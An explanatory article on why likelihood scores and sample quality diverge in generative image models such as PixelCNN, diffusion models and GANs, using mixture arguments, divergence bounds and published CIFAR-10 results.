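Theis and colleagues explained the reversal in theory two years before Grover and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 in 2017. They showed that a model of high-dimensional data can have excellent likelihood and terrible samples, or poor likelihood and great samples. Their proof takes one line of algebra, and they credit its main step to a 2015 workshop paper by van den Oord and Dambre.

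### A good model that mostly outputs static

Let $p$ be a model with an excellent likelihood, and let $q$ be white noise, which picks every colour value at random and so produces television static. A third model flips a weighted coin before each image and uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ 99% of the time. It gives an image $\mathbf{x}$ the probability $0.01\,p(\mathbf{x}) + 0.99\,q(\mathbf{x})$. Probabilities are never negative, so dropping the second term can only make the total smaller:

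$$\log\left[0.01\,p(\mathbf{x}) + 0.99\,q(\mathbf{x})\right] \;\ge\; \log\left[0.01\,p(\mathbf{x})\right] = \log p(\mathbf{x}) - \log 100$$

On any image, the mixture's log-likelihood is at most log 100 (4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits) below that of $p$. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the difference is at most 0.0022 bits per dimension. If $p$ were PixelRNN, which scores 3.00, the mixture would score 3.002 and a results table would still list it as 3.00, although 99 of every 100 samples would be static. Autoregressive models later improved from 3.00 to 2.85, a gain of about 461 bits per image, which is about seventy times the 6.64 bits lost by adding the noise.

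The loss in likelihood is small because it stays fixed while the total number of bits grows with image size. On a greyscale patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the same mixture would lose up to 0.27 bits per pixel, enough to notice when comparing models. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it would lose about 0.00003 bits per dimension. Even a model that produced only one good image in a billion would lose less than 0.01 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

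An autoregressive network could represent this mixture, since the chain rule holds for every distribution. Its first prediction would be almost uniform. Later predictions would depend on whether the prefix looks like the work of $p$ or of $q$. Theis and colleagues give a formula for the weight on $p$ once part of the data is known, and for a prefix it reads

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\ln p(\text{prefix}) - \ln q(\text{prefix}) - \ln 99\right)$$

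where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. If $p$ needs 3 bits per colour value and static needs 8, each real value favours $p$ by 5 bits on average, while the head start of static is only $\log_2 99$, or 6.6 bits. A few pixels into a real image, the network predicts almost exactly as $p$ does, and it has already lost nearly all of the 6.64 bits it will ever lose. During generation, however, it draws its first pixels from nearly uniform predictions. In 99 cases out of 100 the prefix turns out to be static, and the network continues it with more static. Scoring uses only real prefixes, so it reveals almost nothing of this behaviour. For the same reason, the mixture would fill in the missing half of a real photograph about as well as $p$.

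### A lookup table of training images

The converse is easier to believe. A program that stores the training images and returns one at random produces perfect samples. To give it a density, Theis and colleagues place a narrow Gaussian on each stored image $\mathbf{x}_n$:

$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{x};\, \mathbf{x}_n,\, \varepsilon^2 \mathbf{I}\right)$$

Each sample is then a training image with fine noise of width $\varepsilon$, so the samples look real, but the likelihood on test images is very low. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one intensity step out of 256, which is too small to see, and the closest training image to some test image differs from it by 20 steps at every colour value. The exponent of the Gaussian alone then adds $20^2/2 = 200$ nats, or about 289 bits, per colour value to the negative log-likelihood, whereas a uniform guess needs 8 bits.

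If this lookup table replaces the static in the 99% mixture, the log-likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats, because the inequality holds for any $q$, but 99 of every 100 samples look like photographs. Theis and colleagues conclude that any model can gain realistic samples with almost no loss of likelihood, and that the two properties are therefore largely independent.

The construction depends on copying, which the usual scores would not detect. FID compares generated images with training images, so near-copies of the training set score almost perfectly. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel et al., 2022) proposes a measure that detects copying. It treats a model's distribution as a mixture of new images and noisy copies of training images, and defines authenticity as the share of new images. The mixture with the lookup table has an authenticity of about 1%. The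 paper also reports that some celebrated generative models score well on fidelity and diversity simply because they memorise real samples.

A model can also get both good likelihood and good samples without copying. The merged diffusion model of Esfandiari and colleagues uses two models to generate each image, rather than choosing one of them per image. Their image-quality model, EDM, scores 3.21 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 by itself. Using the likelihood model for only the least noisy 4% of the noise scale improved the score to 3.09.

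### Can a model's own probabilities weed out bad samples?

Static has a far lower probability under $p$ than a photograph does, so a program could clean up the first mixture by discarding improbable images. But this filter doesn't work in general. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the example of a simulated coin that produces a 1 very slightly more often than a 0. The most probable long sequence is all 1s, but anyone who saw it would suspect a bug.

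A refined filter would keep images whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy, because nearly all real data have this property in high dimensions. But every sequence of $N$ fair coin tosses has a negative log-probability of exactly $N$ bits, so this filter accepts $N$ heads in a row. For images of Gaussian noise, the filter constrains little more than the overall contrast and ignores whether neighbouring pixels are correlated.

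Theis's own candidate for a measure of realism is

$$U(\mathbf{x}) = -\log P(\mathbf{x}) - K(\mathbf{x})$$

where $K(\mathbf{x})$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $\mathbf{x}$. A thousand 0s from a fair coin have a negative log-probability of 1,000 bits, but a very short program can print them, so $U$ is large and the sequence counts as unrealistic. A typical random sequence has no program much shorter than itself, so $U$ stays near zero. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, and Theis offers the formula as an ideal against which to judge practical methods.

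### How close to the data must a model be?

If the forward KL is exactly zero, the model's distribution equals that of the data and its samples are perfect. Pinsker's inequality extends part of this guarantee to small positive values, with the KL in nats:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of images. It runs from 0 to 1. If an image is equally likely to be real or generated, the best possible judge guesses correctly with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. The 99% static mixture is at a distance of at least about 0.99 from real photographs, because it produces static 99% of the time and the real distribution almost never does.

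Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing once the forward KL reaches 2 nats, because its upper bound on total variation is then at least 1, the largest value total variation can take. For a CIFAR-10 image, 2 nats is 0.0009 bits per dimension, about a tenth of one unit in the last digit of a published score.

That cut-off belongs to Pinsker's inequality, and a sharper bound softens it. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends a less familiar result by Bretagnolle and Huber:

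$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}}$$

Its right-hand side stays below 1 for every finite KL, so likelihood always puts some limit on total variation, but the table shows how weak that limit is. The model in the table is a perfect one with a share of its samples replaced by static, so the static accounts for the whole forward KL. The last two columns are upper limits on total variation, and the static share is the mixture's actual total variation.

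| Forward KL, nats per image | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 | Share of samples that are static | Pinsker limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 9.5% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 39% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 63% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 86% | 1 (no limit) | 0.93 |
| 4.61 | 0.0022 | 99% | no limit | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 99.995% | no limit | 0.99998 |

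The guarantee also does not hold in reverse, since a large total variation may come from differences that no viewer notices. For example, the flows that Danihelka and colleagues trained as WGANs produced coherent faces, but these lay on a surface so thin that it contained almost no real photographs.

### How close were the models?

A score in bits per dimension does not directly measure how closely a model matches the data distribution, because it is the sum of the forward KL and the unknown entropy of the data. A model that scores 3.00 could match the distribution almost perfectly if the entropy is 2.99, or poorly if it is 2.

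A model's forward KL is at least the gap between its score and the best score any model has reached, because the entropy cancels when two scores are compared. On CIFAR-10, the gap between PixelRNN's 3.00 and the 2.35 of Li and colleagues' diffusion model is 0.65 bits per dimension, or about 2,000 bits (1,380 nats) per image. That is nearly 700 times the KL at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting total variation. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound still applies, but it allows a total variation within about $10^{-600}$ of 1.

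Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tried to estimate the entropy itself. They trained autoregressive Transformers of many sizes on about 100 million web images, shrunk to several resolutions, and fitted the loss $L$ as a function of the training compute $C$:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however much compute goes into training. It can be interpreted as the entropy of the images, and the shrinking second term as the forward KL, but this holds only if an unlimited Transformer with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) interprets its fitted curves this way.

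Henighan and colleagues report the fitted entropy and the compute needed to bring the forward KL down to 1 nat. The last column below is calculated from their curves at the 2-nat limit. A petaflop-day is about $10^{20}$ operations.

| Image size | Estimated entropy, nats per image | The same in bits per dimension | Compute for a forward KL of 2 nats, petaflop-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 602 | 4.52 | 50 |
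| 16 × 16 | 2,026 | 3.81 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 32 × 32 | 6,806 | 3.20 | 3 × 10²³ |

At 8 by 8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the estimated entropy, close to the range where likelihood does restrict the samples. At 32 by 32, getting within 2 nats would take more compute than anyone could conceivably use. The figures for the larger sizes are long extrapolations, and *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* argues that the 2020 study overestimated the benefit of larger models relative to more data. But even if the compute estimate for 32 by 32 were wrong by many orders of magnitude, 2 nats would still be out of reach. The entropy estimates also apply only to these web images, so the 3.20 estimate does not conflict with scores below 3 on CIFAR-10.

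### Why the proof does not explain PixelRNN

The mixture shows that a model can have high likelihood and bad samples, but not that maximum likelihood training produces such models. Training would always favor $p$ alone over the mixture, since $p$ has the better likelihood by 4.61 nats, and PixelRNN did not alternate between perfect photographs and static. Some failing of the trained networks made their samples less realistic, but the mixture argument does not identify it.

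The proof also doesn't rule out that the two scores move together among models that people actually train, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013), in *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, tested people on several probability models of small greyscale patches. For each trial they took 64 patches from photographs and shuffled their content without changing the patches' joint probability under a given model. This kept the regularities that the model had captured and destroyed the rest. An observer then saw the original and shuffled sets side by side, each tiled into a texture, and had to pick the real one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

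Models with better likelihoods fooled people more often. Published likelihoods for these models ranged from 2.7 to 3.3 bits per pixel, where higher is better. Observers picked the real texture 96% and 94% of the time against the two weakest models, which describe a patch as a sum of independent components, and 71% and 67% of the time against two intermediate models. Against the best model, which sorts patches into 16 clusters and models each cluster separately, they averaged about 56% over the same patch sizes. This model fully fooled people only on the smallest patches, and on the largest they were right 74% of the time.

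The mixture argument is also weakest for patches this small. On a 5 by 5 patch, mixing in 99% static would lower the log-likelihood by up to 0.27 bits per pixel, almost half the gap between the worst and best models in the experiment. Theis and colleagues add that all the models in the 2013 study minimised the forward KL, and that the correlation might vanish with other training objectives or just with another set of models.

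The correlation was fragile even within the study. Contrast varies a lot from one natural patch to the next, and the weaker models reproduced this variation poorly. When Gerhard and colleagues adjusted the model patches to have the same variation in contrast as the real ones, the ranking changed. Independent component analysis, one of the two weakest models by likelihood, became the hardest to tell from real patches. People were correct 62% of the time, compared with an average of 74% for the other three models in that test. When they reduced the patches to pure black and white, which preserves outlines, the ranking disappeared. The better likelihoods had mostly come from modeling contrast more accurately, and people notice contrast.

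Making a model larger can improve both its likelihood and its samples, but the model with the best likelihood may not produce the best samples. In experiments by Danihelka and colleagues, adding transformations to a Real NVP model trained by maximum likelihood improved both. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* reports that next-pixel loss and the quality of completed images both improve predictably with compute in Transformers trained on 32 by 32 images. The researchers measured completion quality by giving each network the top half of a photograph, letting it generate the bottom half pixel by pixel, and comparing the results with real images using a Fréchet distance similar to FID. For a fixed compute budget, however, the networks with the best completions were smaller and trained on more data than those with the lowest next-pixel loss.

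Among models that are already good, small gains in the training loss may not improve sample quality. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) studies ensembles, which combine the outputs of several diffusion models, and finds that they often fail to improve measures of image quality. To see why, the researchers randomly perturbed a single model's output by enough to change the loss about as much as ensembling does, and FID changed by large and erratic amounts.

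## What do the bits in a likelihood score measure?

A score in bits per dimension averages over every colour value in an image, giving the same weight to a value on the outline of a dog as to one in the grass behind it. Fine texture and camera sensor noise vary from pixel to pixel with little regularity, so they are much harder to predict than the shapes of objects and account for most of the bits. A model can therefore gain likelihood by predicting texture slightly better, even if its objects stay shapeless.

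### More coherent images at the same likelihood

The multi-scale PixelRNN was an early sign of this. It matched the ordinary PixelRNN's likelihood on 64 by 64 ImageNet but produced more coherent samples. According to van den Oord and colleagues, the ordinary model captured less global structure at this size than at 32 by 32. The multi-scale version first generates a small image, then feeds an enlarged copy of it to every layer of the network that draws the full image, so the network has a rough version of the whole scene before it draws the first row.

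In *PixelVAE*, Gulrajani, Kumar and colleagues (2016) got a similar result with a different design. Their model is a variational autoencoder whose decoder ends in a PixelCNN with only a few layers. The PixelCNN can predict each pixel only from a small neighbourhood of earlier pixels, so the latent variables (the random numbers the decoder starts from) have to carry any larger structure. On 64 by 64 ImageNet, PixelVAE scored 3.66 bits per dimension, against 3.63 for PixelRNN and 3.57 for Gated PixelCNN. The 3.66 is an upper bound, so the true score may be slightly better. An image of this size has 12,288 colour values, so PixelVAE trailed Gated PixelCNN by up to about 1,100 bits per image. Even so, the researchers judged its samples significantly more coherent than PixelRNN's, though only by eye.

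They also used photographs of bedrooms to test what each part of the model controls. This model had two levels of latent variables, one for the image as a whole and one on an 8 by 8 grid. They redrew the random choices at one level while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the top level changed the geometry of the room. Redrawing the middle level changed the objects and colours but kept a similar layout. Redrawing the pixel level gave almost indistinguishable images that differed only in shading and exact positions.

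Giving a model the class label can improve its samples with little effect on likelihood. Van den Oord and colleagues gave Gated PixelCNN the ImageNet class of each image as an extra input. The samples looked much better, but the likelihood barely changed. A label for one of 1,000 classes contains at most about 10 bits of information, or 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32 by 32 image, so even a perfect model could not have gained more than that on average.

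### How many bits does shape take?

In *PixelCNN Models with Auxiliary Variables for Natural Image Modeling*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) measured the split. They suspected that PixelCNNs learn shapes poorly because uncertainty about texture dominates the training objective. To test this, they modelled CIFAR-10 images with two networks. The first generates a greyscale version with 16 levels of brightness, which still shows what the objects are and where they lie. The second generates the full-colour image given the grey one.

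The grey image took 0.459 bits per dimension (about 1,410 bits per image), and the remaining colour and texture took 2.52 (about 7,740). The grey image accounts for about 15% of the total, and because it also contains some coarse texture, shape alone must account for less. During training, a 1% reduction in the bits for colour and texture improves the total as much as a 5.5% reduction in the bits for the grey image.

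The model with a separate network for the grey image often produced recognisable cars, dogs and horses, which earlier PixelCNNs rarely did. Its total score was 2.98 bits per dimension (again an upper bound), close to the 2.92 of PixelCNN++. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) tested other splits, using a variational autoencoder for the coarse image and a PixelCNN for the rest. Coarse images of 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels gave scores of 2.94 and 2.93. Grey coarse images gave the best global structure by eye, though Kolesnikov and Lampert's samples were still better in this respect.

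De Fauw, Dieleman and Simonyan (2019), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders*, trained an encoder to learn which detail to discard, whereas a hand-picked coarse image discards detail by a fixed rule. The encoder, similar to the tokenizers in later image models, compresses a 128 by 128 image into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each with 256 possible values. One autoregressive model learns to generate grids of codes, and a PixelCNN learns to generate pixels given the codes.

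De Fauw and colleagues explain why training the encoder together with the PixelCNN by maximum likelihood tends to put the wrong information in the codes. The PixelCNN can't predict noise from earlier pixels, so training strongly favours storing noise in the codes. Colour changes slowly across an image, and under teacher forcing the PixelCNN can predict it from the real neighbouring pixels, so storing it in the codes improves the likelihood little. During generation, the PixelCNN has to predict from pixels it generated itself, and the colours drift.

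They avoided this by training the encoder with an auxiliary decoder, a separate network that they discarded afterwards. One version reconstructs the entire image in one pass. Another hides a small square of the image and predicts its middle pixel, which requires longer-range structure because the nearest neighbours are hidden. With either version, images sampled from the same codes had the same content but varied in colour and texture.

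These models scored 3.34 and 3.41 bits per dimension for codes and pixels together. A model that had learned nothing about the codes would need only 8 bits per code, or 8,192 bits per image, which is 0.17 bits per dimension. The pixels given the codes therefore account for at least 95% of the total. For this reason, De Fauw and colleagues called the combined score uninformative and used sample scores and human judgment instead.

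Their samples were coherent at 128 by 128 pixels but still less realistic than those of BigGAN, a leading GAN of the time. People rated samples from the two hierarchical models 1.43 and 1.41 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. BigGAN received 1.87 or 2.11, depending on a setting that trades variety for quality, and real photographs received 2.94. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred a hierarchical sample to a BigGAN sample 23% of the time. Removing detail from the main modelling task therefore closed only part of the gap in realism.

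### Half the code for less than one grey level

Diffusion models allow a finer breakdown, because they generate an image in order of decreasing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a model that starts from pure noise and reaches a clean image in 1,000 steps. Its bound on the negative log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each step:

$$-\log p(\mathbf{x}_0) \;\le\; L_T + L_{T-1} + \dots + L_1 + L_0$$

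Here $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the clean image, and the bound holds on average over the noise. The first term, $L_T$, is practically zero. Each middle term is the number of bits needed to specify a slightly less noisy version of the image, given the noisier version before it. The last term, $L_0$, is the number of bits needed to specify the exact pixel values, given an almost noise-free version.

For the model with the best CIFAR-10 samples, the terms down to $L_1$ came to 1.78 bits per dimension and $L_0$ to 1.97. Without those last 1.97 bits, the model's estimate of the image differs from the original by only 0.95 grey levels out of 255 (root mean square). So about 53% of the code length describes differences that nobody can see. Random Gaussian errors of that size have an entropy of about 1.97 bits each, so the last step takes about as many bits as encoding pure noise.

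The earlier steps are just as lopsided. The table gives the model's running total on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Point in generation | Bits per dimension so far | Bits per image so far | Typical error, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 0.007 | 22 | 38 |
| Step 700 | 0.029 | 88 | 24 |
| Step 800 | 0.054 | 166 | 18 |
| Step 900 | 0.120 | 368 | 12 |
| Step 1,000 | 1.776 | 5,455 | 0.95 |
| Exact pixel values | 3.75 | 11,520 | 0 |

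By step 900 the model has used 3% of the final code length and is within about 12 grey levels of the original. Errors of 12 levels are visible, for example as blur, so the bits between steps 900 and 1,000 add some visible sharpness. Ho and colleagues also found that large-scale features appear first during generation and details last.

These figures assume an ideal method for transmitting noisy images, which the 2020 paper did not implement. Later work suggests the accounting is realistic. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (Theis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a compression scheme that beat HiFiC, a leading neural image compressor, on 64 by 64 ImageNet. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026) credits the first full implementation to *Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models* (2025), which used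 existing image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Ho and colleagues point out that an autoregressive model is a special case of diffusion in which the "noise" blanks out one pixel at a time. The two kinds of model generate information in different orders. Gaussian diffusion generates the broad layout before the fine detail, whereas a raster-order PixelCNN generates the exact pixel values of the first row, including any noise in them, before any of the object further down.

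### Changing pixels by one grey level

Changing a colour value by one level is invisible to people but has a large effect on likelihood. Li and Kluger (2022), in *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, shifted either half or all of the colour values in test images up or down by one level at random. They scored the altered images with models trained in the usual way. The table gives bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. DenseFlow is a normalizing flow, and the other three models are autoregressive.

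| Model | Original images | Half of the values shifted | All values shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFlow | 2.98 | 3.80 | 4.02 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| PixelSNAIL | 2.85 | 3.83 | 3.99 |
| Sparse Transformer | 2.80 | 3.82 | 3.98 |

On the original images, Sparse Transformer beats PixelCNN++ by 0.12 bits per dimension, a gain that took about two years. After the changes, the gap falls to 0.02 or 0.03. DenseFlow, the weakest of the four models on the original images, becomes the best when half of the values shift. Much of the progress in likelihood therefore came from better predictions of the last bit of each colour value.

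Li and Kluger also treat the rise in every model's score as a sign of brittleness, but part of it is unavoidable. Moving every value up or down at random adds up to one bit of information per value, and if the original values were predictable, even a perfect model's score must rise by most of that amount. The test also raises a model's score for having correctly learned some features of the original images. PixelRNN, for example, learned that the values 0 and 255 are especially common, which worsens its score when values shift by one level. The shrinking gaps are better evidence than the rise.

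The researchers then changed the training objective so that the model would depend less on such detail. Their noise conditional likelihood averages the log-likelihood over many levels of noise $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p_t}\left[\log p_{\theta,t}(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of real images after adding noise at level $t$, and the network receives $t$ as an input. To generate an image, the model samples a slightly noisy version pixel by pixel, then removes the noise by following the gradient of its log-probability. Li and Kluger trained the same architecture, a PixelCNN++ with attention layers, by ordinary maximum likelihood and with three methods of adding noise.

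| Training on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension, original images | Bits per dimension, half of the values shifted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | 2.91 | 3.83 | 46.72 |
| Noise, variance exploding | 2.87 | 3.75 | 32.71 |
| Noise, sub-variance preserving | 2.95 | 3.69 | 23.42 |
| Noise, variance preserving | 3.20 | 3.62 | 12.09 |

The last recipe cut FID by almost three quarters, although its likelihood on the original images was the worst of the four by a wide margin. In this table, FID tracks the likelihood of the slightly altered images, not the originals. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training, because the sampling method also changed and the denoising stage can repair mistakes in the model's own pixels. The first noise recipe improved both FID and the likelihood of the original images, so robustness to noise doesn't always require more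 bits.

### Weighting the noise levels

The weight on each noise level, which set the two versions of W-PCDM apart, determines how much the fine detail matters in training. Ho and colleagues train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy image $\mathbf{x}_t$. Apart from a constant, each term of the likelihood bound is then a weighted squared error:

$$L_{t-1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w_t \,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t)\|^2 \right], \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}$$

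Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ through $\alpha_t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the model's denoising step. Steps count from the clean image, so small $t$ means little noise.

With the paper's noise schedule and $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, the weight is about 0.5 at the first step but about 0.01 at steps 100 and 1,000. Maximum likelihood therefore emphasizes removing noise that is almost invisible. Ho and colleagues tried a simplified objective that sets every weight to 1, which lets the network devote more of its capacity to noisier images, which are harder to denoise.

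| Training objective, CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension (upper bound) | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 3.70 | 7.67 | 13.51 |
| All weights equal | 3.75 | 9.46 | 3.17 |

The simplified objective gave up 0.05 bits per dimension, or 154 bits per image, and cut FID by more than three quarters.

### One expert for each range of noise

If different noise levels determine the two scores, a different model could be used for each range of noise levels. Esfandiari and colleagues tested this with their merged model by varying the noise level at which generation switches from EDM, the image-quality model, to VDM, the likelihood model. Neither model needs retraining. Because the two models use different noise schedules, the program passes the half-finished image from EDM to VDM at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

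The switching point $\eta$ is a position on a logarithmic noise scale, from almost no noise at 0 to almost pure noise at 1. VDM handles the noise levels below $\eta$. The second column of the table gives the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image at $\eta$, calculated from the paper's noise schedule for pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. Above about 100 grey levels, little of the image remains visible. Lower is better in all the other columns.

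| Switching point $\eta$ | Noise at the switch, grey levels | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet32, bits per dimension | ImageNet32, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM only | – | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 3.09 | 2.04 | 3.96 | 7.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.80 | 7.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.69 | 2.03 | 3.76 | 7.39 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
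| 0.4 | 14 | 2.62 | 2.14 | 3.72 | 6.98 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 2.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 6.58 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 2.63 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 6.72 |
| 0.7 | 370 | 2.63 | 6.86 | 3.72 | 7.15 |
| 0.8 | 1,100 | 2.63 | 7.67 | 3.72 | 7.15 |
| 0.83 | 1,550 | 2.64 | 7.73 | 3.72 | 7.11 |
| VDM only | – | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |

On CIFAR-10, a switch at 0.3 improves EDM's likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, or about 1,780 bits per image, and leaves its FID unchanged. The whole gain comes from using VDM where the noise is below about 4.5 grey levels. In the rows from 0.4 down, VDM takes over more of the noisy steps, and FID rises from 2.14 to 9.37 while the likelihood changes by only 0.02 bits per dimension. The steps that account for almost all of the FID difference between good and poor CIFAR-10 samples therefore barely affect the likelihood score. This fits the running totals of Ho and colleagues, whose model needed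 only 0.12 bits per dimension to get within 12 grey levels of the original.

The separation is less clean on ImageNet32. The best FID there is 6.58, which beats both EDM and VDM alone, but it comes from a switch at 0.5, where VDM also handles clearly visible noise. This may be because EDM was weaker on this dataset. No trained version existed, so the researchers trained their own without tuning its settings.

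The merged model's lead over VDM in likelihood is too small to mean much. Esfandiari and colleagues computed a simpler bound ten times for each setting and found 2.64 bits for the best merged model and 2.65 for VDM, with standard deviations between 0.005 and 0.008. They also chose the best switching points from the same scores they report, and tested only images of 32 by 32 pixels. But the main CIFAR-10 result doesn't depend on an exact switching point, because any switch between 0.2 and 0.4 gives nearly the best value of both scores.

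Likelihood and FID can therefore depend on largely separate parts of a model, so a single trained model can do well on both. In the comparison by Esfandiari and colleagues, a consistency trajectory model, which adds a GAN loss to diffusion training, scored 2.43 bits per dimension and an FID of 1.87 on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation.

A PixelCNN has no noise levels to divide between two experts. Each of its predictions covers both a pixel's approximate brightness and its last, nearly random bit, and one network learns both from a single loss. The grey images of Kolesnikov and Lampert and the codes of De Fauw and colleagues add a hand-designed division, giving global structure its own model and loss so that the loss from texture can't outweigh it.

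## Which mistakes does each training objective tolerate?

Maximum likelihood training computes its loss only on real images. The loss rises steeply when the model gives a real image a tiny probability, but it doesn't depend on the model's own samples. A GAN's generator instead learns from the discriminator's response to its samples. When a network can't match the data exactly, the two kinds of training lead to different mistakes.

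### The two directions of KL

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the forward KL gives the reverse KL, an average over images that the model generates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(\mathbf{x})}{P(\mathbf{x})}\right]$$

Suppose some kind of image makes up a share $p$ of the real data and a share $q$ of the model's samples. It contributes $p \log(p/q)$ to the forward KL, and if $p$ is above zero, this term grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. If the kind never occurs in the data, it contributes nothing, however often the model generates it. Generating such images raises the forward KL only indirectly, by leaving less probability for real ones. In the reverse KL, the contribution is $q \log(q/p)$. This is zero for a kind of image that the model never generates, but the divergence is infinite if the model generates any kind that never occurs in the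 data.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN game minimises in theory, compares both distributions with an even mixture of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Since $M$ is always at least half of $P$ and half of $Q$, neither term can exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. So neither omitting real images nor generating unrealistic ones can make the Jensen–Shannon divergence very large.

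### One Gaussian for two peaks

In a one-dimensional example, half of the data come from a Gaussian centred at −3 and half from one centred at 3, each with variance 1. The model is a single Gaussian, so it can't reproduce both peaks. Maximum likelihood gives a wide curve that covers both, with the same mean (0) and variance (10) as the data. The other option is a narrow curve that matches the peak at 3 and ignores the one at −3.

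| | Wide fit | One-peak fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0 and 10 | 3 and 1 |
| Samples between −1 and 1 (data: 2%) | 25% | 2% |
| Forward KL, nats | 0.46 | 8.31 |
| Reverse KL, nats | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, nats | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The wide fit puts a quarter of its samples in the gap between the peaks, where almost no data lie. In an image model, these would be the unrealistic samples. The wide fit still has a much lower forward KL than the one-peak fit, which gives the data near −3 almost no probability. Those points lie about six standard deviations from the one-peak fit's centre and add 18 nats each on average. They make up half of the data, so they contribute 9 nats to the total. Subtracting $\log 2$, because each data peak holds only half of the probability, leaves 8.31 nats.

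Reverse KL is lower for the one-peak fit. All its samples look like data, and the missing peak affects the divergence only by making the model's density near 3 twice what it should be. This gives a reverse KL of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

Like forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for the wide fit than for the one-peak fit, but this ranking depends on the distance between the peaks. With peaks at −10 and 10, the wide fit scores about 0.40 and the one-peak fit still scores 0.22, so the one-peak fit is better. When Theis and colleagues fitted one round Gaussian to a two-dimensional mixture by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the result also fitted a single peak.

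The disagreement disappears when the model can match the data. With two Gaussians instead of one, all these divergences reach their minimum of zero at the true distribution. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) tested a model that cannot match the data, using trained networks to fit a single Gaussian to a mixture under several divergences. The best fit had a standard deviation of 1.83 under forward KL and 1.63 under reverse KL. Each divergence was lowest for the model trained on it. For example, reverse KL was 0.24 for the model trained on reverse KL and 0.34 for the one trained on forward KL.

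Image models, like the single Gaussian, do not fit their data exactly. PixelRNN's forward KL on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.65 bits per dimension, so its training objective could greatly affect the kind of errors it made. Its softmax lets it give high probability to two separate intensities without favoring the values between them, which the wide Gaussian cannot do. PixelRNN's surplus probability goes instead to combinations of pixels that never occur together in photographs.

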